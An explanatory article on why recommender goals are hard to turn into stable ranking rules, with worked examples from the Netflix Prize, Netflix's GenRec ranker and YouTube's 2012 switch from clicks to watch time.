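# Why it is hard to turn a recommender's goals into a stable ranking rule

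## What a ranking rule has to do

A recommender system is software that picks items from a large catalogue and puts them in order for a particular user. Video services, social networks, music services and online shops all use them. On YouTube, a recommender produces the home page and the column of suggestions beside a playing video. In its help pages for creators, YouTube says the system's goals are to help each viewer find videos they want to watch and to maximise viewers' long-term satisfaction. To sort videos, a computer needs a number for each one, so somebody has to turn these goals into a way of calculating that number, which is called the ranking rule.

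### From a catalogue to a sorted list

Most recommenders work in two stages, which *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes for YouTube. The first stage, candidate generation, quickly and roughly cuts the whole catalogue to a few hundred items. In the second stage, ranking, prediction models estimate how the user would respond to each remaining video, such as whether they would click, like it or keep watching. The ranking rule turns those estimates into one score per video, and the system sorts the videos by score. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by a working group of academics and industry veterans, adds a step at each end. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's policies, and a final re-ranking adjusts the sorted list, for instance so that one channel does not fill the page.

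Ranking the full catalogue would take too long, so recommenders first narrow it to a smaller set of candidates. A program that computed the match between every user and every post would be millions of times slower than an optimised one, according to Arvind Narayanan's 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. The ranking rule orders only the candidates, so it can't recover a post that the first stage removed.

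Training that makes a model better at ranking can also make it worse at supplying candidates. In *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) took language models that generate a user's likely next item and trained them further by rewarding correct guesses. On a set of Amazon reviews of office products, the top ten results became more accurate, but the share of users whose actual next item appeared anywhere in the top 500 fell from 52.8% to 47.7%.

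Some newer systems merge the stages, though Chen and colleagues still treat passing candidates to a separate ranker as the common case. *Gryphon-v2* (2026) describes a single model at Yandex Music that replaced more than fifteen candidate generators and the rankers that followed them, and raised the number of active users by 1.41%. Even this model learned to rank from the scores of a larger ranking model, so someone still had to decide what a high score should mean.

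### Why the goal cannot be the score

A ranking rule has to score each video for a person immediately, but that person's satisfaction develops over months. Someone who watches fifty short videos a day will see about nine thousand in six months. The platform can then observe whether they still use the service, and perhaps how they answer a survey, but it cannot tell which videos made them more or less satisfied.

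Designers therefore use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. The usual proxy is engagement, meaning any measure built only from users' moment-to-moment behavior, such as clicks, likes or minutes watched. Its great advantage is that the data is plentiful. Narayanan estimates that a person who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years generates records on more than half a million videos.

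There are usually several proxies between the company's goal and the ranking score. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) distinguish four levels in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, a paper that grew out of a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. The company watches broad figures such as daily active users or revenue. Teams are accountable for the effect of their changes over six to twelve months. Decisions to launch a single feature rest on one or two weeks of data, and the ranking function itself uses predictions such as the probability of a click. Each level gives results sooner than the one above it but is less closely tied to the original goal.

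Users' behaviour can be only loosely related to a recommender's goals. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) point out in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* that a user may reply to a post out of anger, click on it to find out what it is about, or watch addictive videos out of temptation. Surveys get closer to the goal, but few users answer them, so platforms train models to predict everyone else's answers. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with real responses, which means they accounted for roughly 4% of the variation.

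### The weighted sum

Since no one signal is good enough, platforms combine several. The common method is to multiply each predicted response by a chosen weight and add the results:

score = w1·P(like) + w2·P(comment) + w3·E(minutes watched)

P(like) is the predicted probability that this user will like this video, P(comment) is the predicted probability that they will comment on it, and E(minutes watched) is the expected number of minutes they will watch. The weights set how much each prediction counts relative to the others. If w1 is 10 and w3 is 1, a like predicted with certainty counts as much as ten expected minutes of viewing.

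Take two invented videos, a lecture and a clip of a quarrel, with w1 = 10 and w3 = 1 throughout:

| Video | P(like) | P(comment) | E(minutes) | Score if w2 = 20 | Score if w2 = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture | 0.04 | 0.01 | 6 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Quarrel | 0.10 | 0.08 | 3 | 5.6 | 7.2 |

The lecture ranks first when comments have a weight of 20, but the quarrel overtakes it at about 34 and is first at 40. It is hard to imagine anyone arriving at 34 by thinking about what a comment is worth.

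Suppose w2 stays at 20, but creators start to end their videos with a question and every predicted comment probability doubles. The scores are then the same as when the weight doubled, and the quarrel ranks first again. A new prediction model with higher estimates would have the same effect. A stable rule keeps the intended balance between goals when models, content and user behaviour change, and a fixed formula does not guarantee this.

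Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking rules in practice typically have a weighted sum of this kind at their core, but often add hundreds of other terms and adjustments. Some platforms instead train a neural network to produce the score, after staff have assigned values to different kinds of past behaviour.

### Three difficulties

Formalisation, or stating a goal as a calculation, is difficult partly because the words for goals are hard to define. When Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) listed the values a recommender might serve, in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, their main problem was defining overlapping and often vague concepts. The values also conflict. For example, a platform that infers a user's illness might help that user but would invade their privacy. Jannach (2022), in *Multi-Objective Recommender Systems*, adds conflicts between parties. On a hotel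 site, the guest wants a cheap room near the centre, the hotel wants to appear in the list, and the site wants its commission.

The same signal can also mean different things from different people and on different devices, which a single list of weights cannot account for. YouTube's 2021 post *On YouTube's Recommendation System* gives the example of a viewer who shares every video they watch, including those they would rate at one or two stars, so a share from them carries little information. In an interview that PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported in September 2026, YouTube director Todd Beaupré said the right weighting varies even for one person. He said time spent may matter more on a television, and a like may reveal more on a phone, where it takes less effort.

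Short ranking rules are practical because staff can see from a weighted sum why one video ranked above another. Companies also value this clarity in the metrics they use to judge changes. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that a group of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities was sceptical of elaborate metrics, because people lose trust in a number when nobody can explain why it moved. But a ranking rule short enough to read gives a like the same weight for every user, and may rank poorly for that reason.

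In theory, the best weights might be those that keep the most users coming back over the long run, but Cunningham and colleagues found no agreed way to estimate them, since testing every combination would take too many users and too much time. A recommender can also predict the wrong thing accurately. Jannach and Bauer (2020) observe in *Escaping the McNamara Fallacy* that a shop that predicts perfectly what a customer will buy gains little by recommending it if the customer would have bought it anyway. They examined 117 papers on recommenders from two leading AI conferences and found that over 92% relied only on offline evaluation, which tests a model on recorded data before any user sees its output.

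The outcomes of a rule are also hard to predict because people respond to it. Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A participant in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop gave the example of a team whose past experiments show that changes that raise activity on day 7 also raise it on day 60. If the team then sends every user a notification every seven days, activity on day 7 will rise, but it will no longer reliably predict activity on day 60.

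Creators also respond to the ranking rule, asking for likes and comments when they believe these help their videos. *Choosing the Right Weights* (2023) models them as producers who change their work to attract whichever behaviours the weights reward. The formula then uses predictions about a different mix of videos from the one staff used to choose the weights.

Retraining a recommender can also have unexpected effects. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports on a large short-video platform's campaign to encourage people to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the scores of short clips in which celebrities urged viewers to rest. Late-night use among the viewers who got the boost rose by 14.75%, and their overall use rose by 2.18%. Higher use persisted for weeks after the campaign ended. Because the platform chose those viewers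 at random, there is strong evidence that the boost caused the rise. Luo, Yao and Zhang infer the explanation from activity logs. Many viewers apparently liked celebrity videos that the recommender had seldom shown them, their responses became training data, and the updated recommender showed them more such videos.

### A/B tests and their limits

Platforms run experiments because nobody can work out such effects by reasoning alone. In an A/B test, the platform gives a changed system to randomly chosen users and compares them with users who keep the old one. Random choice makes the groups alike on average, so a difference in their behaviour should come from the change. Platforms with more than ten million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, according to Sigerson and colleagues, and a typical one lasts between three days and three months.

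Tests of that length miss slow effects. YouTube once lowered the scores of "trashy" and tabloid-style videos. After three weeks watch time was down by 0.5%, but after three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. Facebook removed some of the ranking terms that penalise low-quality content for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active.

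Reversals like these seem to be uncommon. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 Netflix tests in which the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95% of the time, and most of their participants did not think reversals were a widespread problem. But two months is a short time for measuring long-term satisfaction. The participants also named changes to content quality among the cases where reversals occur, and those are the changes a platform makes when it tries to move beyond engagement.

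The other weakness is that effects spill from one group to the other, and running every test for longer would not fix this. Effects can spread through shared training data. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes an experiment that recommended more recent content to one group. Those users watched more of it, and their activity entered the shared training data, which changed the control group's algorithm too. Effects can also spread through competition for attention. If a platform boosts half of its creators, their videos get more than half of the views, including some that would otherwise have gone to the other creators. *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference* (2024) shows how this can make the boost look more effective than it is.

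Platforms can isolate the groups in an experiment so that each set of viewers gets videos only from its own set of creators. *The Price of Isolation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Snap, measured the effect of this isolation by running such an experiment without testing any change. With a tenth of viewers in the group, cutting the available creators from 70% to 10% reduced the time those viewers spent on new, unfamiliar content by 12.3%. The loss across the whole feed was about a tenth as large, but these experiments are usually meant to study new content.

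Experiments that compare groups of users cannot measure some effects of a ranking rule. If a rule damages public debate, it harms users in both groups and people who use neither version, so comparing the groups does not reveal the damage. Narayanan considers harms of this kind impossible to measure by experiment even in theory. Creators' responses are hard to measure for a similar reason, since few creators will change how they make videos because of a rule that applies to 1% of their audience.

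### The cases

Six of the eight cases that follow come from video services: Netflix, YouTube at three points in its history, TikTok, and Kuaishou (a Chinese short-video company). They pursue much the same goal by very different means, from a single exact target to scores that a model learns from data. The other two cases, Facebook and Twitter (now X), mainly rank posts and are included because their weights became public and people have measured the effects.

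That is unusual, because platforms publish only part of their rules, and YouTube says it has no set formula to list. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, described Twitter's first code release as a heavily redacted and incomplete part of the system. PPC Land noted that X removed the weights when it published code again in January 2026. Without the weights, an outsider can learn that comments count but cannot tell whether the lecture or the quarrel comes first. Moehring and colleagues want the law to require platforms to disclose their weights, along with the results of experiments that run for at least a year.

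## Netflix's prize for predicting ratings

In 2006 Netflix mainly rented out DVDs by post. Subscribers ordered films on its website and could rate any film they had seen from one to five stars. A program called Cinematch predicted how many stars each subscriber would give to other films, and Netflix based its recommendations on those predictions. The company wanted to recommend better films, but a computer can check only whether a predicted rating matches the real one, not whether a recommendation is better. So on 2 October 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could predict ratings 10% more accurately than Cinematch.

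### The target

Researchers outside Netflix had published many methods for predicting ratings but had tested them on a few million ratings, while Netflix had about a billion. Netflix's small team would have needed a long time to try the methods at that scale, so the company's chief executive, Reed Hastings, suggested a contest, according to *The Million Dollar Programming Prize* (Bell, Bennett and colleagues, 2009).

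Netflix published 100,480,507 ratings, which 480,189 anonymous subscribers had given to 17,770 films over about seven years. It kept back another 2.8 million and asked contestants to predict them. The measure of accuracy was the root mean squared error, or RMSE:

RMSE = √[ (1/N) · Σ (predicted rating − actual rating)² ]

Root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings. Perfect predictions score 0. Because the differences are squared, one prediction that is two stars off adds as much to the average as four that are one star off.

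According to *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (Feuerverger, He and Khatri, 2012), a program that predicted each film's average rating would score about 1.05. Cinematch scored about 0.95, and the prize required 0.8572. More than 50,000 contestants competed to reduce the typical error by about a tenth of a star.

To prevent teams from winning by guessing at the hidden ratings, Netflix split those ratings at random into two halves and showed each team's score on one half on a public leaderboard. The prize depended on the other half, and only Netflix saw those scores. Netflix also limited each team to one submission a day, because every score revealed something about the hidden ratings.

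The eventual winners still found a way to use the leaderboard. They used each published score to calculate how closely a set of predictions followed the hidden ratings, which helped them decide how much weight to give that set. Töscher, Jahrer and Bell estimated in *The BigChaos Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* (2009) that combining 800 sets this way would make their leaderboard error look about 0.0007 better than their error on the other half of the hidden ratings. A penalty on large weights removed nearly half of that gap. Few ranking rules have a separate hidden test to protect them against Goodhart's law. Creators on a video service see every day how the rule treats their videos, and the platform has no second, hidden audience on which to check the result.

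The winning team, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, reached 0.8567 in 2009, an improvement of 10.06%. A rival team matched that score to four decimal places but submitted its entry twenty minutes later.

### Matrix factorisation

The best single method in the early part of the contest was matrix factorisation. It treats the ratings as a table with a row for every subscriber and a column for every film. About 99% of the cells in Netflix's table were empty, and the task was to fill them. In this invented example, question marks stand for missing ratings:

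| Viewer | War film (1, 1) | Romantic drama (1, −1) | Action comedy (−1, 1) | Romantic comedy (−1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (1, 1) | 5 | 3 | ? | 1 |
| Ben (−1, 1) | 3 | ? | 5 | 3 |
| Cleo (0.5, −0.5) | ? | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The method produces the numbers in brackets. It first gives every viewer and every film a short list of arbitrary numbers, here two each. To predict a rating, it multiplies the viewer's first number by the film's first number, does the same with their second numbers, and adds both results to an average rating, here 3. It then compares its predictions with the known ratings and changes all the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the predictions come close to the known ratings, and the same calculation fills in the blanks.

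Ana's predicted rating for the war film is 3 + (1 × 1) + (1 × 1) = 5, which matches the rating she gave it. Ben hasn't rated the romantic drama, but his predicted rating is 3 + (−1 × 1) + (1 × −1) = 1, so it would be a poor recommendation for him.

Nobody tells the program what the numbers should mean. In the example, the first number happens to separate serious films from comedies, and the second separates action from romance. Real models used 20 to 40 numbers, and Bell and colleagues note that some may match an idea as vague as quirkiness, or nothing a person could name.

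Nine ratings are too few to determine all the fitted numbers in the example, so other values would match the ratings equally well but give different predictions for the blanks. Netflix's subscribers had given about 200 ratings each on average, but the most common count was 19. Contestants therefore added a penalty for large fitted numbers, which keeps predictions for people with few ratings close to the average.

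The contestants also learned that which films a person rates helps predict what they will like, whatever scores they give. Someone who has rated many fantasy films will probably like *The Lord of the Rings*, even if they gave the others rather low marks. People's choices of what to watch were therefore already useful evidence of their tastes, although Netflix was still offering the prize for predicting star ratings.

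### A lower error with a worse list

RMSE measures how close each prediction is to the truth, but a recommender has to put films in order. Suppose a subscriber would give film A five stars and film B four, and two models make these predictions:

| | Film A | Film B | RMSE | Film ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rating | 5 | 4 | | A |
| Model 1 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 0.55 | B |
| Model 2 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.27 | A |

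Model 1 is 0.6 stars too low on film A and 0.5 too high on film B, so its RMSE is √[(0.36 + 0.25) / 2] = 0.55. Model 2 is 1 star too low on film A and 1.5 too low on film B, so its RMSE is √[(1 + 2.25) / 2] = 1.27. Model 1 is far better by the contest's measure, but it puts the wrong film first. Model 2 underrates both films but still ranks them correctly, because the order depends only on which prediction is higher.

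An example with two films shows only that this can happen. Over millions of ratings, a model with a much lower error will probably also order films better. It is less clear that a small reduction in error improves the order, and small reductions decided the contest. RMSE gives every rating equal importance, so a team could improve its score by better distinguishing films a subscriber would give one star from those they would give two, even though neither kind belongs near the top of the list. The hidden ratings also covered only films that people had chosen to rate, whereas a recommender has to choose among films they have never tried.

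Some of the remaining error was probably unavoidable, because people's inconsistent ratings limit how accurate any prediction can be. Amatriain writes in *Big & Personal* (2013), his account of recommendation at Netflix, that this limit was fairly close to the prize threshold. Academic researchers kept competing over such margins. *Escaping the McNamara Fallacy* criticises a culture in which the main aim is often to beat other algorithms by a few percent.

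### What Netflix used

A year into the contest, a team from AT&T Labs won a $50,000 progress prize for an improvement of 8.43%. It had spent more than 2,000 hours on a combination of 107 sets of predictions and gave Netflix the code. Netflix picked out the two best methods. Matrix factorisation alone scored 0.8914, and a kind of neural network called a restricted Boltzmann machine scored 0.8990. The two made different mistakes, so averaging them did better than either alone, according to course notes from the University of Edinburgh. A simple blend of the two scored 0.88, about 7.5% better than Cinematch. The other methods in the combination together added about one percentage point.

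Netflix put both methods into production. Its engineers first had to make them handle more than 5 billion ratings, up from the 100 million that the contest versions could handle, and adapt as members rated more films. *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015) reports that Netflix was still using algorithms from the contest to predict ratings in 2015. Netflix never implemented the final ensemble, the combination of models that won the grand prize, and the popular story in Techdirt's *Why Netflix Never Implemented The Algorithm That Won The Netflix $1 Million Challenge* is true only of that ensemble.

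Three teams built that ensemble together, combining about 800 sets of predictions. These came from matrix factorisation, restricted Boltzmann machines and methods that compare a film with similar ones, along with neural networks and decision trees that combined the results of other models. Some models corrected for the average length of the film titles a person had rated, or for the share of those titles that contained a number. These corrections were legitimate ways to lower the error, but it is hard to imagine anyone including them in a plan for recommending better films. Töscher and colleagues found that 18 sets of predictions were enough to pass the 10% mark on the leaderboard, but 11 of those were blends of other models.

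Amatriain gives two reasons why Netflix did not use the full ensemble. The first is that when Netflix tested some of the new methods, the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the engineering work needed to put them into production. This reason would have applied even if the company had kept renting DVDs.

Meanwhile, Netflix's business had moved from DVDs to streaming, and its work on recommendations had expanded beyond predicting ratings. Even if the ensemble had been easy to run, it would have improved rating predictions, which Netflix now needed less.

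### Why streaming made stars less useful

When Netflix sent out discs, a star rating was the main evidence that a subscriber had watched one. Streaming let it record what people watched, on which device and at what time of day, and which recommendations they passed over. It also had much less time to help them choose. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt report that a typical member loses interest after browsing for 60 to 90 seconds and looking at 10 to 20 titles.

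Predicted ratings became one ingredient among several. Amatriain gives a basic formula for ranking films:

score = w1 · popularity of the film + w2 · this viewer's predicted rating + b

The constant b is the same for every film, so it does not affect the order. A program can learn w1 and w2 from records of what members watched. The predicted rating, which Netflix had offered $1 million to improve, is only one term in this weighted sum, and adding further kinds of data improved the ranking greatly. In 2017 Netflix replaced star ratings with a thumbs-up and thumbs-down, a change it announced in *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs*.

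By 2015, Netflix judged changes to its recommender by whether members kept their subscriptions. All its streaming revenue came from monthly fees, and members could easily cancel, so staying was good evidence that they valued the service. But retention was already high and hardly changed. If half the members in a test stayed, Netflix needed about two million people in each group to detect a difference in retention of 0.1 percentage points.

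Netflix's staff therefore also measured hours viewed, which were strongly correlated with retention. But it was again hard to turn a goal into a calculation. A series may have 60 hour-long episodes and a film lasts about two hours, so counting hours gives far too much credit to long series. Counting the different titles watched probably gives too much credit to films.

Testing also became slower. In the contest, teams could learn their scores as soon as they submitted predictions, while Netflix's A/B tests of recommendations typically ran for two to six months. Netflix still tested algorithms on recorded data to decide which ones to A/B test, but the results did not predict A/B test outcomes as well as its staff wanted. Tests on recorded data assume that members would have watched the same things if Netflix had recommended something else.

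Staff could not rely on their own judgement either. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt show two lists of titles similar to the political drama *House of Cards*. One looks more relevant and includes the original British series, but the other, which favours popular titles more, did better in an A/B test.

### GenRec

By 2026 Netflix was also recommending games, live events and podcasts. Its rankers used thousands of inputs that engineers had designed by hand, and each new kind of content required a lot of new work. *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes a ranker built on a large language model, the type of model behind chatbots. Netflix trains an openly available model on its catalogue and viewing data, then trains it further to rank titles. The model receives a member's history as text, along with details such as the device and time of day, and scores every title in the catalogue.

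Each training example pairs a member's history with a title the member then watched for a long time or responded to strongly in some other way. The model turns its scores into probabilities, and training raises the probability of that title and lowers those of the others. This avoids the problem with RMSE in the example above, because subtracting 1 from every score would leave the probabilities unchanged. They depend only on the differences between scores.

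If the model learned only to imitate past behaviour, it might recommend too much binge-watching and too little that is new to the member, or favour videos over games. Netflix therefore gives each training example a weight, r:

loss = −r · log P(title the member chose)

Training reduces the loss, so an example with a weight of 2 has twice the influence of an example with a weight of 1. Suppose that members with a certain history are equally likely to go on to another episode of a familiar series or to a film of a kind they have never tried. With equal weights, the model would learn to give each title a probability of 50%. If the film's examples have a weight of 2 and the episode's have a weight of 0.5, it will learn 80% for the film and 20% for the episode.

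Netflix calculates the weights with separate reward models, programs that estimate how valuable a piece of behaviour is. Some use past data to estimate how strongly a kind of viewing is linked to members returning, exploring more of the catalogue or staying active. Others adjust the balance between films, series, games, live events and podcasts, and between new and older titles, to suit Netflix's business aims.

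The reward models turn part of a vague goal into a calculation by assigning a single evening's viewing a value for long-term satisfaction. But that value is based on correlation, so if members who would have stayed anyway especially like a certain documentary series, watching it may earn a high reward even though it did nothing to keep them.

Staff still have to choose which long-term outcomes count as signs of satisfaction, and how much exposure a podcast should get compared with a film. They also set the thresholds for strong engagement, which differ between kinds of content. They use recorded data to tune a further set of weights, which balance the ranking task against other training tasks such as predicting text. The hand-set weights have moved from the ranking formula into the training process, where each one's effect on a member's list is harder to see. YouTube and Kuaishou have also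 replaced hand-written formulas with learned ones.

Cost limited what Netflix could use, as it had with the winning ensemble. In early experiments, Netflix got further gains from reinforcement learning, in which a model produces rankings and adjusts itself according to the rewards they earn. But it kept the simpler weighting method because reinforcement learning made training much more expensive.

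GenRec also needs frequent retraining. When the underlying language model was up to date, the extra training for ranking improved accuracy on recorded data by 35–50%. Two weeks later the benefit had grown to about 80%, partly because the underlying model no longer reflected which titles were popular and what members wanted.

In tests on recorded data, GenRec's mean reciprocal rank was 1.6% higher than that of Netflix's existing ranker. This measure is the average of a score that is 1 if the title a member chose is first in the list, a half if it is second, a third if it is third, and so on. GenRec needed about a fortieth as many labelled examples, not counting the data used in its earlier training on Netflix's catalogue and viewing records.

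Netflix then ran a four-week A/B test on about 10% of its traffic. GenRec raised the company's core metric by 0.006%. The gain was statistically significant but very small, so the more useful result is probably that GenRec used far fewer hand-designed inputs and still matched a system Netflix's engineers had refined for years.

The test gives little evidence about whether the reward weights make members more satisfied. It compared GenRec as a whole with the old ranker, and Li and colleagues report no trial of GenRec without the weights. The test was also shorter than those Netflix typically ran in 2015.

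## YouTube's change from clicks to watch time

When YouTube started building its recommender in 2008, its home page showed everyone the same popular videos, which few people watched. Most viewers came from searches or links on other sites. YouTube later personalised the page, and by 2011 its engineers were using machine learning to get as many clicks as possible. In March 2012 the company switched to watch time, the minutes people spend watching, because clicks had proved a poor sign that viewers had found what they wanted.

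### How a click objective produced clickbait

Views rose sharply when YouTube began to maximise clicks, because each click added to a video's view count. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015), based on an interview with Cristos Goodrow, reports that the rise looked like a success at first. Goodrow's team, which he had led since taking charge of search and recommendations in early 2011, then noticed that viewers often hopped quickly between videos instead of watching a long one to the end.

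People decide whether to click on a video from its title and thumbnail (the preview picture), and neither has to match the video. Goodrow gave the example of someone looking for footage of a recent fight. YouTube might recommend a video with a punch in the thumbnail and a knockout in the title, but the video itself would just show a man in his living room talking about the fight. A viewer who opened three such videos before finding the footage clicked four times, while one who found it immediately clicked only once, so the worse recommendations got more clicks.

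Clickbait titles and thumbnails attract clicks to videos that people then abandon. In a 2012 post explaining the switch, YouTube acknowledged that its recommendations had rewarded videos for attracting clicks rather than for keeping viewers engaged, and gave thumbnails showing cleavage as an example. Some creators came to depend on those clicks. After the switch, one complained to Goodrow that he had quit his job to make videos and could no longer pay his mortgage. Goodrow called the videos misleading.

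This is an example of Goodhart's law. A click is reasonable evidence of interest if titles describe videos honestly, but it becomes weaker evidence once creators write titles to get clicks. Changing a title takes much less work than making a better video, which probably helped the practice spread.

### The switch to watch time

In September 2011 Goodrow emailed YouTube's leaders, proposing that the company aim to increase watch time, other things being equal. He needed six months to persuade them, according to *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences*, an essay that retells the story from John Doerr's *Measure What Matters*. Goodrow thought that people who stayed with a video were probably getting more from it than people who kept clicking. He expected satisfied viewers to watch longer, which would bring in more advertising and attract more creators, who would give viewers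 more to watch.

YouTube also had a simpler reason to like the idea, since it can show more advertisements to people who watch for longer. Goodrow may still have been right about viewers, but higher revenue after the switch would have been weak evidence that they were more satisfied, because revenue would also have risen if people had merely found it harder to stop watching.

YouTube's *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012) told creators that YouTube would still take clicks into account when ranking videos, but that time watched would matter more. It compared ranking by clicks to recommending television programmes based on how many people flipped past them while changing channels. In October YouTube began to change its search results in the same way.

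YouTube started the new recommendations on 15 March 2012, and daily views immediately fell by about 20%. ClickZ's *YouTube is "on pace to eclipse TV" thanks to savvy algorithm use* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that views fell partly because people stayed with videos for longer, and that some executives and creators objected to the change. Goodrow told Business Insider that he alternated between pride and panic until the data showed that as many people were visiting as before and that watch time was rising.

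YouTube had judged earlier changes by views, and by that standard it would have had to reject the change to watch time. An experiment could show that views would fall and watch time would rise, but not which mattered more. YouTube's leaders had to settle that by argument before they could judge the result.

There is good evidence that the switch increased watch time. Average watch time rose from one minute in May 2011 to four minutes in May 2012, but the new ranking had been running for only two months of that year, so other changes may have contributed. YouTube's experiments with search results are stronger evidence because they tested the ranking change itself, and people in them clicked less and watched more.

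### A billion hours a day

Later in 2012, watch time became a target for the whole company. Efrati, in *YouTube Revenue Lags Forecasts as Competition Mounts*, reports that chief executive Salar Kamangar and his deputies decided in the autumn to increase viewing tenfold, to a billion hours a day, by the end of 2016. That would equal about a fifth of all the time people spent watching television. Optimistic forecasts at the time were for 400 million hours.

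YouTube reached the target in October 2016. Goodrow announced the result a few months later in *You know what's cool?* and described the billion hours as representing people's enjoyment of the videos. The total can't show how much of the growth came from the ranking rule, because more people also got smartphones and fast connections during those four years, and creators uploaded more videos.

According to Fortune (2019), Google uses corporate metrics of this kind to guide most business and technical decisions, including how it pays staff and builds its recommender. YouTube could therefore use watch time at all four of Cunningham and colleagues' levels, from the company's broad figures down to the predictions in the ranking function. This made it easier for YouTube's teams to work towards the same goal. But if minutes watched were a poor guide to what viewers valued, the company's main target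 would not reveal the problem, because it measured minutes too.

### Predicting minutes with a click model

In 2016 Google researchers Covington and Adams wrote that staff constantly adjusted YouTube's final ranking formula in response to A/B tests, but that it was generally a simple function of expected watch time per impression. An impression is one showing of a video in someone's recommendations. Most impressions get no click and therefore no watch time, but they still count in the average.

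YouTube predicted watch time by modifying logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes such as clicks. For each impression, a neural network takes in hundreds of details, such as how many videos the viewer has watched from the same channel, and combines them into a single number, s. Logistic regression converts s into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The odds, p / (1 − p), therefore equal e^s. For example, if p is 0.2, the odds are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25.

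Training adjusts the model to reduce the error between its predicted probabilities and what viewers did. An ordinary click model counts every impression once. YouTube instead weighted each clicked impression by the time the viewer spent watching, measured here in minutes, and gave each unclicked impression a weight of 1. A click followed by ten minutes of viewing therefore had ten times the influence of an unclicked impression, and a click followed by half a minute had half the influence. To rank videos, YouTube used the trained model's odds, e^s, as the estimate of watch time.

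To see why the odds estimate watch time, take N impressions that look the same to the model, so that it has to give them all the same p. Viewers clicked on k of them and watched for a total of ΣT minutes. The weighted error that training tries to reduce is

loss = −ΣT · log p − (N − k) · log(1 − p)

The first term pushes p up and the second pushes it down. The loss is lowest where the two balance:

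ΣT / p = (N − k) / (1 − p)

Rearranging this gives the odds:

p / (1 − p) = ΣT / (N − k)

Dividing the top and bottom by N turns ΣT into E(T), the average watch time per impression, and turns k into the click rate, k/N:

odds = E(T) / (1 − click rate)

When clicks are rare, the denominator is close to 1, so the odds are close to E(T). *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (Zhan, Pei and colleagues, 2022) gives the same derivation and puts YouTube's click rate at around 1%. At that rate, the odds would overstate E(T) by about 1%.

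Suppose YouTube shows a video 1,000 times and gets 20 clicks and 100 minutes of viewing. The true average is 100 / 1,000 = 0.100 minutes per impression, and the learned odds are 100 / 980 = 0.102, which overestimates the average by 2%. The value of p is about 0.093, far above the click rate of 0.02, so after this kind of training p is no longer the probability of a click.

The approximation is worse for videos that get many clicks. At a click rate of 20%, the model divides the true average by 0.8, so its estimate is 25% too high. The error would not affect the ranking if every video had the same click rate, but in practice it favors videos with high click rates. A video with a 20% click rate and a true average of 0.09 minutes would score 0.113 and rank above a video with a 2% click rate and a true average of 0.10 minutes, which would score 0.102. An easy correction is to count each clicked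 impression a second time as an unclicked one with a weight of 1. The denominator is then N, and the odds equal E(T) exactly.

Covington and Adams tested the weighting on recorded data from the following day. They took pairs of videos that a viewer had seen on the same page, one clicked and one not, and checked which the model scored higher. If the unclicked video scored higher, they counted the minutes the viewer had spent on the clicked one as wrongly predicted. Giving all impressions equal weight raised this error by 4.1%, while leaving out some mathematical transformations of the inputs raised it by only 0.2%.

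That is good evidence that the weighting helps a model predict watch time. But the test measured errors in minutes, which favoured a model trained on minutes, so it does not show whether watch time is the right thing to predict.

The method also depends on viewers choosing what to click. *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026) points out that a full-screen feed that plays the next video automatically provides no reliable clicks or refusals to learn from.

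### When clicks and minutes disagree

Expected watch time is the click rate multiplied by the average number of minutes watched after a click. The two invented videos below show how it can reverse an order based on clicks:

| Video | Click rate | Minutes per click | Clicks per 1,000 impressions | Minutes per 1,000 impressions | Learned odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man talking about the fight | 10% | 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 0.056 |
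| Footage of the fight | 2% | 5 | 20 | 100 | 0.102 |

The man in his living room gets five times as many clicks as the footage but half as many minutes of watch time, so ranking by clicks would put him first and ranking by watch time would put the footage first.

Clicks still matter under the new rule, because viewers have to start a video before they can watch it. If the man keeps his viewers for one minute instead of half a minute, his video also gets 100 minutes per 1,000 impressions. It then ranks higher, with learned odds of 0.111 against 0.102, because of the error described above. Ranking by watch time penalises a misleading thumbnail only if viewers leave soon enough, so a creator who can delay their disappointment may still benefit from one.

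### Why YouTube trained on watches

For the first stage of recommendation, candidate generation, YouTube trained its model on watches, counting a completed video as a positive example. Likes and survey answers express an opinion more directly, but Covington and Adams explain that records of watching were orders of magnitude more plentiful than likes, dislikes and survey answers. This mattered most for less popular videos. A video about repairing an old radio might have 300 completed views but only two likes and no survey answers, so a model trained on likes would have almost no evidence of who wanted to see it.

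A small group of very active viewers produced a large share of YouTube's data, so YouTube took a fixed number of training examples from each user. This improved the results of live tests.

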